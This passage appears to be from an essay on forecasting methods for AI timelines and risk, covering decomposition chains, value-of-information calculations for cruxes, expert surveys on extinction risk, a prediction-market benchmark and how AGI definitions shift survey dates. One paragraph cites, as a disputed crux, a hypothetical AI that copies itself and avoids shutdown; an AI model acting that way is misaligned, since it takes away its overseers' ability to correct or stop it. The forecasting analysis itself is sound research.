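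The blogger niplav looked for direct evidence on chains of probabilities and found very little. His review, *The Evidence for Question Decomposition is Weak*, relies mainly on a 2006 survey of judgemental forecasting by Lawrence and colleagues, who wrote that only a few studies had compared decomposed forecasts with those of a control group. One was the 1990 work on trends and seasonal patterns mentioned earlier. In another, several special events had disturbed a series at once, and people did better when they estimated the effect of each separately. As niplav points out, neither task is much like multiplying the probabilities of a string of events. Lawrence and colleagues also note that splitting can make forecasts worse when the parts are less familiar than the whole, or when there are so many that people get tired.

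After a reader objected that the evidence against decomposition was just as thin, niplav changed the title to *There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition*. The new title is a fairer summary, although he still considers the theoretical objections to chains decent evidence against them. Another reader suggested that whether decomposition helps depends on the question. This is hard to dispute, but it leaves open which questions benefit.

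He proposes a small experiment in which four forecasters divide 70 questions among themselves and spend 20 minutes on each, using either a chain or some other method, chosen at random. This would take each of them about six hours, but it could detect only a huge effect. If Brier scores on single questions have a standard deviation of 0.25, the difference between the average scores of two groups of 35 questions has a standard error of 0.06. That is about the difference between the score of someone who always says 50% and that of a rather good forecaster. Answering every question by both methods, with different people using each, would help because some questions are much harder than others. Experiments on language models can use far more questions.

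The fixed 20 minutes does address another problem. A reader of niplav's review pointed out that decomposition is confounded with effort, because people who have to split a question also think about it for longer. Conditioned assessment requires at least three judgements instead of the one needed for a direct answer, so some of its benefit might come from the extra thought. There was some sign of this in the film and tobacco experiments, where direct guesses were best in the group that had to use all its time.

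If splitting a question gets a forecaster to spend an hour on it, she benefits whether the gain comes from the splitting or from the extra effort. But if effort explains the whole gain, she could spend the hour looking up base rates instead and avoid the biases of a long chain.

### Ten conditions for transformative AGI

The best-known chain about AI is in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023), an entry in an essay contest run by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders call AI transformative only if it can do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, at human cost or less. They give ten steps, each with a probability conditional on the ones before it.

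| Step, by 2043 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| We invent algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% | 60% |
| We invent a way for AGIs to learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% | 3.8% |
| We invent and scale up cheap, good robots | 60% | 2.3% |
| We massively scale up production of chips and power | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation does not derail it | 70% | 0.7% |
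| Delays caused by AI itself do not derail it | 90% | 0.7% |
| Wars do not derail it | 70% | 0.5% |
| Pandemics do not derail it | 90% | 0.4% |
| Severe depressions do not derail it | 95% | 0.4% |

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders argue that getting above 10% would take probabilities that feel unreasonably high. Changing the factors shows which disagreements matter.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| None | 0.4% |
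| Avoiding derailment by war rises to 90% | 0.5% |
| All five derailments become impossible | 1.1% |
| The algorithm and learning steps become certain | 1.7% |
| The cost step becomes certain | 2.5% |
| The odds of every step double | 3.3% |
| Every step rises to 90% | 35% |

Even raising one step to 100% cannot bring the answer above 2.5%. But someone who disagrees slightly with all ten steps, doubling the odds of each (from 60% to 75%, for instance), gets an answer eight times as high. So the conclusion is robust if the forecasters' mistakes on different steps are unrelated, but not if the forecasters are too pessimistic about AI in general.

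Allyn-Feuer and Sanders knew about the multiple-stage fallacy and say they avoided it by conditioning properly. They say their probability for the expansion of chip production would be far below 46% if it were unconditional. They also give 41% for transformative AGI by 2100, which requires their ten steps to average about 91%, so they are evidently willing to give high probabilities when they think those are justified.

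They also argue that 0.4% is less confident than it looks, because it results from being uncertain about many steps. This argument works only if the doubts about each step are independent. Suppose a forecaster is undecided between two views of AI, one that gives every step a 90% chance and another that gives every step 30%. Her average for each step is 60%, and ten steps at 60% give 0.6%. But ten steps at 90% give 35%, and ten at 30% give almost zero, so if she finds the two views equally plausible, her forecast should be about 17%.

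Online critics of the essay found a clear case of insufficient conditioning in the war step. Much of the risk in that step came from a possible Chinese invasion of Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. But if the world has already scaled up chip production massively, Taiwan matters less. Sanders called this a great criticism and accepted that their estimate might rely too much on where factories are today. Even so, raising that step's probability to 90% only moves the total from 0.4% to 0.5%.

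A more damaging objection is that the steps aren't all necessary, because progress on one can make up for failure on another. If algorithms become ten times as efficient, the same work needs a tenth of the chips. One critic compared the essay's method to estimating the chance that the sum of five random quantities is above average by calculating the chance that all five are. The sum has a 1 in 2 chance of being above average, but the chance that all five are is 1 in 32. Using conditional probabilities doesn't fix this, because steps that the target doesn't require still lower the estimate.

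The essay partly allows for such trade-offs. For example, its probability of enough chips is an average over a wide range of possible requirements. Learning faster than humans is harder to defend as a necessary step. If AGI arrived in 2028, it would have 15 years to learn at human speed, which is long enough to train a surgeon. The step is a serious obstacle only if AGI comes late, so its 40% probability depends on when AGI arrives, which the chain doesn't include.

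The chain also includes events that could derail progress but none that could speed it up. One critic proposed adding three "rerailments". These were an international race to build AGI, an expensive AGI that makes scientific breakthroughs, and an economic boom that increases investment in AI. If each has a 5% chance of leading to AGI despite a derailment, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95³, or 14%, and the overall probability of AGI rises from 0.4% to about 14%. Even at 1% each, it rises to 3.3%. Sanders agreed that the forecast had not given probabilities to such scenarios and that including them was very reasonable.

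The 14% shows that a forecast of 0.4% needs an argument that alternative routes are almost impossible, because even a small chance of one can easily exceed the probability of the whole chain. But the 14% is not a serious forecast either. It assumes that any one of these events would be sufficient, even in worlds where cheap robots are decades away, and the 5% figures are as much guesses as the numbers in the original chain.

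### The same steps in late 2026

Three years later, the best evidence concerns software. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares results on five benchmarks with forecasters' expectations. On RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine learning problems, the score was 0.60 when they made their forecasts. Their median forecast was 1.1, and the result was 1.13. On a test of professional cybersecurity tasks, they expected 62% and the result was 82%. Only the result on fixing real software problems fell short of the median forecast.

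The AI Futures Project tracks a milestone it calls "Automated Coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than its AI. In a 2026 update, Kokotajlo moved his median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. By that autumn, the group's forecasters thought that even a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive during 2027.

These are forecasts rather than events, and none is about robots, chip factories or wars. Sanders himself says that AGI by 2043 is much, much more likely than transformative AGI by then. He also points out that an AI can learn some things faster than humans without learning everything faster. For example, self-driving cars have needed far longer than teenagers to learn to drive.

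The software evidence matters mostly for what it implies about the other steps. Sanders and his critics agreed that they disagreed most about how fast AI would improve itself. In his view, automating half the work at a company with 400 employees would be like having 800, which is useful but not revolutionary, because researchers would still have to wait for chips and experiments. METR's estimate for Anthropic, described earlier, goes further because it suggests a doubling in the speed of progress, not just in staff. But the estimate applies best to tasks that are easy to measure, and steps such as building power stations require more than better training methods.

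Suppose a forecaster is now certain of the algorithm and learning steps. If she leaves the other probabilities unchanged, her forecast is 1.7%. But success by about 2028 would leave 15 years for the remaining steps, with AI systems helping. The original probabilities also covered cases where the algorithms came just before the deadline. If she therefore raises the cost step to 60% and the robot and chip steps to 80% each, her forecast rises to 14%, even with all five derailment risks unchanged. It depends much less on the software than on whether cheap robots and new factories would quickly follow the software.

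## Measuring what a subquestion would reveal about the target

A forecaster looking for cruxes can easily think of more of them than she has time to research. Their value of information tells her which answers would matter most. Calculating it requires a measure of uncertainty, usually *entropy*. If a yes-or-no target has probability x, its entropy in bits is

H(x) = −x log₂ x − (1 − x) log₂(1 − x)

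Entropy is highest, at 1 bit, when the probability is 50%, and zero when the answer is certain. At a probability of 10%, it is 0.469 bits.

The value of information is the entropy today minus the average entropy after learning the crux's answer. Let p be the target's probability today, q the probability that the crux's answer is yes, and p₁ and p₀ the target's probability after a yes and after a no. Then

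value of information = H(p) − q × H(p₁) − (1 − q) × H(p₀)

In the earlier example of the benchmark and automated AI research, p was 38%, q 70%, p₁ 50% and p₀ 10%. The forecaster's entropy today is 0.958 bits. A yes would leave her with 1 bit and a no with 0.469 bits, for an average of 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.469 = 0.841 bits. The value of information is the difference, 0.117 bits, or about 12% of her initial uncertainty.

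A yes would move her forecast from 38% to 50%, making her slightly less certain than she is now. Her uncertainty falls only on average, because a no would make her more certain.

The same calculation works with the Brier score. Knowing the answer would lower her expected score from 0.236 to 0.7 × 0.25 + 0.3 × 0.09 = 0.202, an improvement of 0.034. The two measures can rank cruxes differently, so a comparison should use only one.

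### Dramatic but unlikely events

Suppose the forecaster thinks of an event that would make automated research by 2028 certain, but gives it a 1% chance. Her forecast would rise from 38% to 100% if the event happened and fall to 37.4% if it didn't. The value of information is 0.014 bits, about an eighth of the benchmark's.

A subquestion with a low value of information can still turn out to have an important answer, because the value is an average over all possible answers and the surprising ones are unlikely. METR's report on Anthropic, for example, changed Kokotajlo's forecast a great deal, even though his model had implied that such a large speed-up was very unlikely.

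Whether an event is too unlikely to matter also depends on how likely the target is. If the target has a probability of only 0.1%, much of that probability may depend on an event with a probability of 0.5%.

### Asking experts for cruxes

McCaslin and colleagues used the value of information to look for good questions about whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100, defined as the population falling below 5,000 with AI as a proximate cause. They interviewed 21 experts on AI or existential risk and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Each interviewee gave a probability of extinction and then named events that were at least 10% likely and would raise that probability a lot, usually one for each of three dates before 2100. The researchers turned these ideas into 75 forecasting questions, most of which had precise criteria for a yes.

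Eight superforecasters then rated the questions, first spending about a minute on each. Thirteen of the 75 advanced to a second round, with about 20 minutes per question. For each of these, a rater gave the probability that the answer is yes and the probability of extinction if it is yes. These two numbers and the rater's overall probability of extinction determine the probability of extinction if the answer is no.

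The raters put extinction at 0.25% on average, which leaves only 0.025 bits of uncertainty to remove. Someone who puts it at 17% has 0.66 bits. To compare people with such different forecasts, McCaslin and colleagues divide a crux's value by the person's entropy. This gives the share of the person's uncertainty that the answer would remove on average, which is 12% in the benchmark example.

The superforecasters also rated ten AI questions from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold Markets, which the researchers had chosen mainly because many people had answered them. Nine of the 13 interview questions scored higher than all ten platform questions. Among questions resolving by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the platform questions (p = .025). Among those resolving between 2050 and 2070, they were eleven times as informative, but the difference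 was not statistically significant (p = .10).

The platform questions were a weak comparison. People on these sites mostly answer questions that interest them for their own sake, and nobody had chosen these ten as indicators of extinction risk. Two of them, one about language models playing chess and one about AI-made films, scored 0.00%. The study therefore does not show that interviewing experts produces better cruxes than a good forecaster could write alone in an afternoon.

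One rater's answers also had a large effect on the results. One question was whether, by 2030, AI systems will block a substantial number of people from their money, from voting, from travelling or from something similarly important. It removed 3.6% of the raters' uncertainty on average, mostly because of this rater, who gave the event a 0.5% chance but would raise the probability of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. Since 0.5% × 10% = 0.05%, the event accounted for half of the extinction risk this rater saw. The question therefore scored 25% for this rater even though the event was so unlikely. Without this rater's answer, the question's average would be about 0.5%, and the interview questions resolving by 2030 would be about six times as informative as the platform questions instead of nine.

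### The same crux for different people

McCaslin and colleagues also surveyed 11 experts who were much more worried about AI and put the probability of extinction at 17% on average. Each expert rated three or six randomly selected questions. The table shows the average share of their uncertainty that an answer would remove.

| Crux | Superforecasters | Worried experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI blocks many people from money, voting, travel or the like by 2030 | 3.6% | 1.3% |
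| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years until 2030 | 1.7% | 0.6% |
| By 2030, experts think cheap extinction-level pathogens will be feasible | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| By 2070, AI investment is high but safety is neglected and difficult | 0.5% | 10.2% |
| No aligned AGI exists by 2070 | 0.4% | 14.7% |
| AI matches human intelligence by 2040 (platform question) | 0.1% | 4.2% |

Only four to six experts rated each question, and no difference between individual questions was statistically significant in either group. Still, the two columns differ so much that a crux's value clearly depends on who is forecasting. The experts found the platform question about human intelligence more informative than most of the interview questions, so the ninefold advantage applies only to the sceptics who took part in that comparison.

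The same answer can move people's forecasts in opposite directions. If no aligned AGI (roughly, one that pursues the goals its developers intend) exists by 2070, the experts would on average multiply their probability of extinction by 1.5, while the superforecasters would multiply theirs by 0.8. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters took the absence of an aligned AGI as a sign that no AGI of any kind had arrived.

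Guessing what other people will find informative is also hard. The researchers asked five colleagues who knew the experts' views well to pick promising questions for the experts. One question the researchers drew at random from the bottom half of the ratings, about AI systems buying goods on their own, was the second most informative of the experts' seven questions for 2030.

For the experts, the questions resolving soonest, by 2030, removed 0.6% of their uncertainty on average, compared with 5.9% for those resolving between 2050 and 2070 (p = .043).

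The values of separate cruxes cannot be added, because the information in their answers overlaps. So McCaslin and colleagues asked seven of the superforecasters to consider all 16 combinations of answers to four top questions. If all four bad events happened, the group's probability of extinction would be 10.7 times as high as before, and if none did, 0.3 times as high. But between the main survey and this one, at least seven months later, two of the seven had raised their overall probability of extinction about fourfold, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%. Recent news or thinking through the scenarios may have changed their minds. Either way, their beliefs were not very stable, so small differences in the value of information are hard to trust.

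### Cruxes between two camps

People can also use a crux to settle a disagreement. In an *adversarial collaboration*, people with opposing views work together to find out why they disagree. The Forecasting Research Institute, where McCaslin and colleagues also did their study, organized one in April and May 2023 on the risk that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. It brought together 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters, and 11 experts concerned about the risk. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project over eight weeks, and the typical concerned expert spent 31.

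The two groups hardly persuaded each other. The sceptics' median probability rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Both groups looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. Learning the answer to one of the best questions would close only about 5% of the gap between them on average, or 1.2 of the 22.7 percentage points that separated the median pair.

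According to the Forecasting Research Institute, one of the strongest cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI system had developed dangerous capabilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps, but a real demonstration would have made them more concerned. The concerned experts would have worried less if AI had improved for years without such a demonstration. The institute reported that progress in many AI capabilities did not seem to be a strong crux, nor did AI's near-term economic effects.

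Capability progress probably mattered so little because both groups already expected it. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned experts 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. They disagreed far more about what would follow. The concerned experts' median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The same kind of evidence can be a strong crux for another target, such as the date of automated research. The AI Futures forecasters changed their dates for that because of news about the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. Someone who doubts that automated research would lead to extinction could accept the new dates and remain just as sceptical.

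Coherence also makes a large disagreement hard to close. A coherent forecaster expects the crux's answer to leave her forecast unchanged on average. The gap between two coherent people's forecasts can therefore shrink on average only if they also disagree about how likely a yes is.

Suppose a concerned forecaster thinks there is a 60% chance that METR will find dangerous capabilities, and puts the risk of extinction at 30% if it does and 5% if it doesn't, or 20% overall. A sceptic gives the finding a 10% chance, and puts the risk of extinction at 1% with it and 0% without it, or 0.1% overall. If METR finds nothing, the gap between them shrinks from 20 percentage points to 5. If it does find dangerous capabilities, the gap grows to 29 points. A neutral observer who gives the finding about a 30% chance would expect an average gap of 12 points. In practice, though, the two camps' expectations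 for the years before 2030 explained little of their disagreement, so answering questions about those years could not settle much of it.

### Reading a crux's value from market prices

*CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) measures how traders on a prediction market reacted to an answer, whereas McCaslin and colleagues' raters had to imagine their own reactions. The researchers selected 293 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket as targets, leaving out sports, cryptocurrency and weather. For each target, they picked a random period of up to 30 days and gave eight language models up to ten news articles from before it began. Each model then proposed one crux that would have an answer by the end of the period. Another model, with access to a news archive, determined the answer and when it became known, and people who checked a sample agreed with it 92.6% of the time. The researchers then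 compared the target's average price in the 24 hours before the answer became known with its average in the 24 hours after.

Prices don't reveal the value of information directly. The formula requires the target's probability both after a yes and after a no, but only one of these happens. Dai and colleagues instead score each price movement by its *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a measure of how far a probability has moved. If p is the price before and p′ the price after, the score is

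p′ log₂(p′/p) + (1 − p′) log₂((1 − p′)/(1 − p))

In the benchmark example, a yes moves the forecast from 38% to 50% and scores 0.043 bits, while a no moves it to 10% and scores 0.291 bits. Weighted by their probabilities, the scores average 0.7 × 0.043 + 0.3 × 0.291 = 0.117 bits, which is the value of information. The average score of many cruxes therefore estimates their average value, provided that prices are coherent and that each crux's answer caused the price movement. A single score is not the crux's value, since the crux in this example would score either 0.043 or 0.291 bits but has a value of 0.117 bits.

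| How the moment was chosen | Average score in bits |
|---|---|
| Crux from Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.016 |
| Crux from Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.014 |
| Crux from GPT-5.4 | 0.013 |
| Cruxes from the five other models | 0.009 to 0.012 |
| Random hour in the period | 0.007 |
| Best hour in the period, with hindsight | 0.129 |

For a market at 50%, a score of 0.016 corresponds to a movement of about 7 percentage points, 0.007 to about 5 points, and 0.129 to about 21 points. Prices always move a little, and every movement raises the score, so even a randomly chosen hour scores above zero. Random timing alone would produce almost half of the best model's score.

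Only the top three models scored significantly above random timing, and Dai and colleagues did not correct for testing eight models. A standard correction would require a p-value below about 0.006, a threshold that Gemini and GPT-5.4 do not meet. However, the scores have a correlation of 0.90 with the models' general ability, which would be surprising if the scores were only noise.

The largest price movement often comes from news that nobody could have foreseen, so the hindsight figure is not a realistic goal. The method also misses some of what a good crux reveals. For 64% of the cruxes, the answer was no because the event had not happened by the deadline. Traders adjust the price gradually as the deadline approaches and the event becomes less likely, so the price changes little on the last day. The method therefore tends to understate the effect of a no, which is the answer that would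 move the forecast most in the benchmark example.

### An arrest or a formal charge

Thieves stole jewels from the Louvre in October 2025, and traders on Polymarket bet on whether any of the jewels would be returned by 31 December. Claude Opus 4.6 proposed the subquestion of whether French police would identify or arrest a suspect by 15 November. DeepSeek-V3.1 proposed the subquestion of whether a suspect would be both arrested and charged by the same date.

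On 25 October, the French authorities announced two arrests and the price rose from about 24% to 43%, so the first crux scored 0.135 bits. Formal charges followed four days later, but by then traders had taken most of the news into account, and the second crux scored only 0.002 bits.

The second question scored badly because most of what its answer could reveal came out before the question resolved. The answer would have been informative on 21 October, since anyone who learned then that a suspect would be charged would also have known that there would be an arrest. A forecaster who wants to learn as early as possible should ask about the first event that would change her mind.

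Such differences in wording are common. Dai and colleagues looked at pairs of very similar cruxes that both contained a numerical threshold. The thresholds differed in 84% of these pairs, and in 24% one answer was yes and the other no.

A vague crux can also score too well. Another target was whether the pop group NewJeans, which was in a contract dispute with its label, would perform again in 2025. GPT-5.4 proposed asking whether the group or its label would announce talks about restarting group activities. Llama 3.3 70B proposed asking only whether the group or its members would make a public statement about their plans. The announcement that the group would return came on 12 November, and both cruxes scored 0.502 bits. But a yes to Llama's question reveals very little, since the members could have said they were splitting up for good. Its crux scored as well as GPT-5.4's because traders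 reacted to the content of the announcement, and the method credits a crux with all the news that arrives at the same time as its answer.

### Changing a belief and improving a forecast

A crux can change someone's mind without making her more accurate. Suppose that automated research has a 38% chance whether or not agents solve the benchmark in the example. The forecaster still believes that the chance is 50% if they do and 10% if they don't, so she expects the answer to improve her Brier score by 0.034, but acting on it worsens her expected score by the same amount. She can't detect the problem from her own calculation, because it uses the same mistaken probabilities.

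This problem especially affects the extinction study, since its values come entirely from the raters' own conditional probabilities. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how accurate such forecasts are. At first, raters often committed the conjunction fallacy, giving answers that made the crux and extinction together more probable than extinction alone. Most of the uncertainty about the main target will also remain for decades, so when the first cruxes resolve in 2030, researchers will only be able to check whether raters change their forecasts as they predicted.

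Dai and colleagues knew how all their targets had turned out, so they could test accuracy directly. They had three smaller language models forecast each target from the same news articles, once without a crux and once with a crux and its answer. With Claude Opus 4.6's cruxes, the average Brier score improved from 0.198 to 0.176. Cruxes from all eight models improved it at least a little, including those from models that had done no better than random timing on the price measure.

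The improvement was small for GPT-5.4, although it had the third-highest price score. Dai and colleagues noticed that many of its high-scoring cruxes were about announcements and intentions, which can move prices without being strong evidence of what will happen. Across the eight models, the price score and the Brier score after seeing the cruxes had a correlation of 0.65 in the expected direction, which is suggestive but could be chance with so few models.

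Unlike real forecasters, the forecasters in this test made predictions at the start of the period already knowing the answer to a question that would only be settled later. Dai and colleagues did this deliberately to isolate what the answer contributes. The experiment doesn't show whether the models could have predicted those answers themselves.

Forecasting a crux is much less useful than knowing its answer. In the benchmark example, the 70% chance of a yes is already part of the 38% forecast, so writing it down adds nothing. Research helps only if it changes the 70%. Suppose that after a week studying the benchmark, the forecaster would put the chance of a yes at either 90% or 50%, and she considers both results equally likely. Her forecast for automated research would then be 46% or 30%. The week's work is worth 0.020 bits, about a sixth of the value of the answer itself. If she could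 look up the answer to another crux worth only 0.05 bits, she should do that first.

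## How the definition in the question moves the AGI date

The best evidence on how much the forecast date for AGI depends on the definition comes from four surveys of machine learning researchers that the research group AI Impacts has conducted since 2016.

AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) received responses from 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues, and used two versions of its main question. Some respondents forecast "high-level machine intelligence", which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Others forecast "full automation of labor", when machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than humans. Both versions excluded work where being human is an advantage in itself, such as jury service, and concerned what is feasible rather than what anyone adopts. The combined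 forecast gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 and of full automation of labor by 2116.

An occupation is made up of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply, they can do every occupation. Full automation therefore cannot come later than high-level machine intelligence, but the respondents put it 69 years later. AI Impacts randomly assigned 1,714 people to one version of the question and 774 to the other, so differences between the groups can't explain a gap that large.

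Relaxing the definition from every human task to almost every task ought to give an earlier date, but it seems to have made little difference. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), a paper on a survey from late 2019, reports a 50% chance by 2060 that machines will be able to do "every or almost every" task that humans can do. AI Impacts' surveys put the 50% date for every task at 2061 in 2016 and 2060 in 2022. The samples differ, so this comparison is rough.

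### Tasks and occupations in four surveys

The gap between tasks and occupations has appeared in every survey. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) describes the first, in which 352 researchers put full automation 122 years away. The latest survey collected its answers in December 2024, but the results came out only in September 2026. Its dates are 2042 for tasks and 2098 for occupations, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio.

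| Survey | Every task (50% date) | Every occupation (50% date) | Gap | Ratio of waiting times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years | 2.7 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years | 3.7 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years | 3.9 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years | 4.1 |

Researchers now expect both high-level machine intelligence and full automation sooner than they did in 2022, but they still expect full automation to take about four times as long. The gap in years has almost halved, while the ratio of the two waits (last column) has risen slightly, so the smaller gap is not good evidence that researchers are becoming more consistent.

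The wording also moves the date more than eight years of news about AI did. The date for tasks came 19 years closer between 2016 and 2024, while asking about occupations instead of tasks in the 2024 survey moves the date by 56 years.

The 2024 survey analysed answers from 1,580 respondents, about 10% of those invited. According to the survey report, the sample probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, who now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts drew it. The answers also predate the AI progress of 2025 and 2026. According to Portfolio, it is unclear why the gap between the two questions is so large, though the different definitions and ways of asking may contribute.

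### Why occupations seem harder than tasks

One likely cause is the questions that came first. According to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the paper on the 2023 survey, the 774 people in the occupations group first forecast when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then had to think of an occupation that would be among the last to become automatable before they forecast full automation.

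These preliminary questions are a small decomposition. Full automation arrives when the last occupation becomes automatable, so someone who has just thought of a very hard occupation can't sensibly give a date earlier than that occupation's. The date for "every task" also depends on the hardest task, but people who haven't been asked to think of one may answer an easier question, such as when AI will be about as clever as a person. That would be unnoticed substitution, and it would make 2047 too early. The list of occupations could also make 2116 too late, since naming obstacles makes failure seem more likely, as support theory predicts. AI Impacts could measure the effect of the preliminary questions by asking some people about full automation without them.

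The instructions also differed, because AI Impacts told people in the tasks group to assume that science continues without major disruption, and its published text of the occupations question has no such line. Respondents who feared a war or another disaster might therefore have given full automation a later date, but this can explain only a small part of the gap. In the 2023 survey, respondents gave full automation a 10% chance by 2037. The chance for tasks rose from 10% in 2027 to 50% in 2047, so by 2037 it was perhaps 30%. For fear of a disaster to lower that 30% to 10%, respondents would have had to see a two-in-three chance that one would stop AI progress within 14 years.

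The later date is particularly uncertain because of how the answers were combined. Half the respondents named the years by which they expected a 10%, 50% and 90% chance, and the other half gave probabilities for 10, 20 and 40 years ahead. AI Impacts fitted a smooth curve, a gamma distribution, to each person's three answers and then averaged the curves. The average curve reaches 50% in 2116, which may be far from a typical respondent's answer. Respondents who gave probabilities were not asked about any year after 2063, so their curves are extrapolated beyond that point. But extrapolation did not create the gap between the two definitions, because they already differ at the 10% level, where the waits are 4 and 14 years.

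AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends pooling the two versions and reporting a range. The surveyed experts' pooled forecast is a 20% chance that automating all tasks or occupations will be feasible by 2048, and 80% by 2103. Pooling makes sense if both versions are noisy measures of one belief, and the range is a fairer summary than 2047 alone. But pooling doesn't show which of the two contradictory dates should be revised.

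### Two lists of tests on Metaculus

Metaculus has tried to avoid such ambiguity by defining AGI through specific tests. One of its questions asks when the first "weakly general AI" will be publicly known. *How would we evaluate if an AI is an AGI?* lists the four things a system must do:

- pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, in which judges converse with a human and a machine and try to tell which is which;
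- score at least 90% on a version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, a multiple-choice test that requires knowledge about the world;
- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, using only images of the pages;
- explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, using only the screen and the standard controls, with the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play.

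One unified system has to do all four, so a developer can't pass by bolting a game-playing program onto a chatbot.

The other question, about the "first general AI system", also requires a single system but sets harder tests. They include passing a two-hour Turing test with images and audio, assembling a complicated model car with a robot, answering questions from many academic subjects, and solving programming problems like those in job interviews. According to the text reproduced on Manifold, the question can be resolved by a demonstration of such a system, a credible statement from its developers that it meets the criteria, or a majority vote of a committee made up of the question's author and two AI experts.

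In August 2025, the median forecast for weakly general AI was April 2027. By 26 July 2026 it had moved to August 2028, while the median for the first general AI system was October 2032. The forecast for weakly general AI had also moved later before August 2025. Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* quotes a Metaculus median of 18 October 2025 at the time the market opened. Yet AI systems' scores on many benchmarks rose sharply over the same period.

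Part of the delay arises because each month without a qualifying system rules out the earliest dates. In August 2025, the forecasters' median was 20 months away. Suppose they thought the milestone was equally likely to arrive in any given month, provided it had not arrived already. After 11 months without it, their median would still be 20 months away, in March 2028. The passage of time would then account for 11 of the 16 months by which the median moved. But a forecaster who expects AI to keep improving should think arrival becomes more likely each month. In that case, the passage of time accounts for less than 11 months of the shift, and at least five months are left unexplained.

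The criteria could explain the rest. All four tests must be passed, so the date depends on the last one, and better scores on the other three or on unrelated benchmarks do not bring it closer. In February 2026, Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School who writes about AI, suggested that only the Atari game, *Montezuma's Revenge*, remained. Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) summarises his tally, in which GPT-4.5 had passed the Turing test, GPT-3 the Winograd test and GPT-4 the SAT. But these are three different models, and the question requires one model to pass every test. A newer model would probably do well on all three, but someone has to run them and also have it play the game, and a company that sells coding agents has little reason to do that.

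It is also debatable whether AI has passed the Turing test. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argues that this test is the hardest of the four because it is the only one in which judges try to expose the machine. One Manifold trader who bet against weak AGI by the end of 2025 gave *Montezuma's Revenge* and the unified system as reasons. These comments make the explanation plausible, but they come from a handful of people and don't establish why Metaculus forecasters as a group changed their dates.

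The order of the dates also suggests that the criteria measure something other than general ability. The AI Futures forecasters expect a superhuman AI researcher during 2027, before the July median for an AI that is only "weakly" general. Different people made the two forecasts, and the AI Futures forecast came later, but the two need not contradict each other, since an AI could replace human researchers without anyone testing it on an Atari game.

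### A panel that has to agree

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a regular panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. Running the system must also cost no more than five times as much as equivalent human labour.

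In April and May 2026, panelists gave the probability that more than half the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, rather than forecasting the date of such a system directly. They then gave the year in which they expected this agreement, assuming it would happen. The median expert answered 80% and 2050, and the median superforecaster answered 80% and 2047.

| Question | What machines must do | 50% date | Date of forecast |
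|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | Four tests, including an Atari game | August 2028 | July 2026 |
| Metaculus, first general AI system | Four harder tests, including robotic assembly | October 2032 | July 2026 |
| AI Impacts, high-level machine intelligence | Every task, better and more cheaply than humans | 2042 | December 2024 |
| Institute's superforecasters | Nearly all non-physical professional work, at up to five times human cost | 2047, if before 2100 | April–May 2026 |
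| Institute's experts | The same | 2050, if before 2100 | April–May 2026 |
| AI Impacts, full automation of labor | Every occupation, better and more cheaply than humans | 2098 | December 2024 |

Quoting 2050 as the experts' median date for AGI leaves out the condition on their forecast. Given that condition, they put the chance of AGI at 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying by 0.8, the probability that the condition holds, gives 40% and 60%, so the unconditional chance reaches 50% around 2057. This calculation treats the median answers as if one person had given them all, but it shows that removing the condition moves the median date roughly seven years later.

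The Institute's definition sets a high standard for quality, but it is less strict than high-level machine intelligence in other ways because it excludes physical work and allows higher costs. The panel still forecast a later date, even though its members had seen more than a year of further progress. This could be because the panel is more varied than AI Impacts' group of machine learning researchers. The detailed description of professional work may also have reminded panelists of obstacles, as the list of occupations may have done for AI Impacts' respondents.

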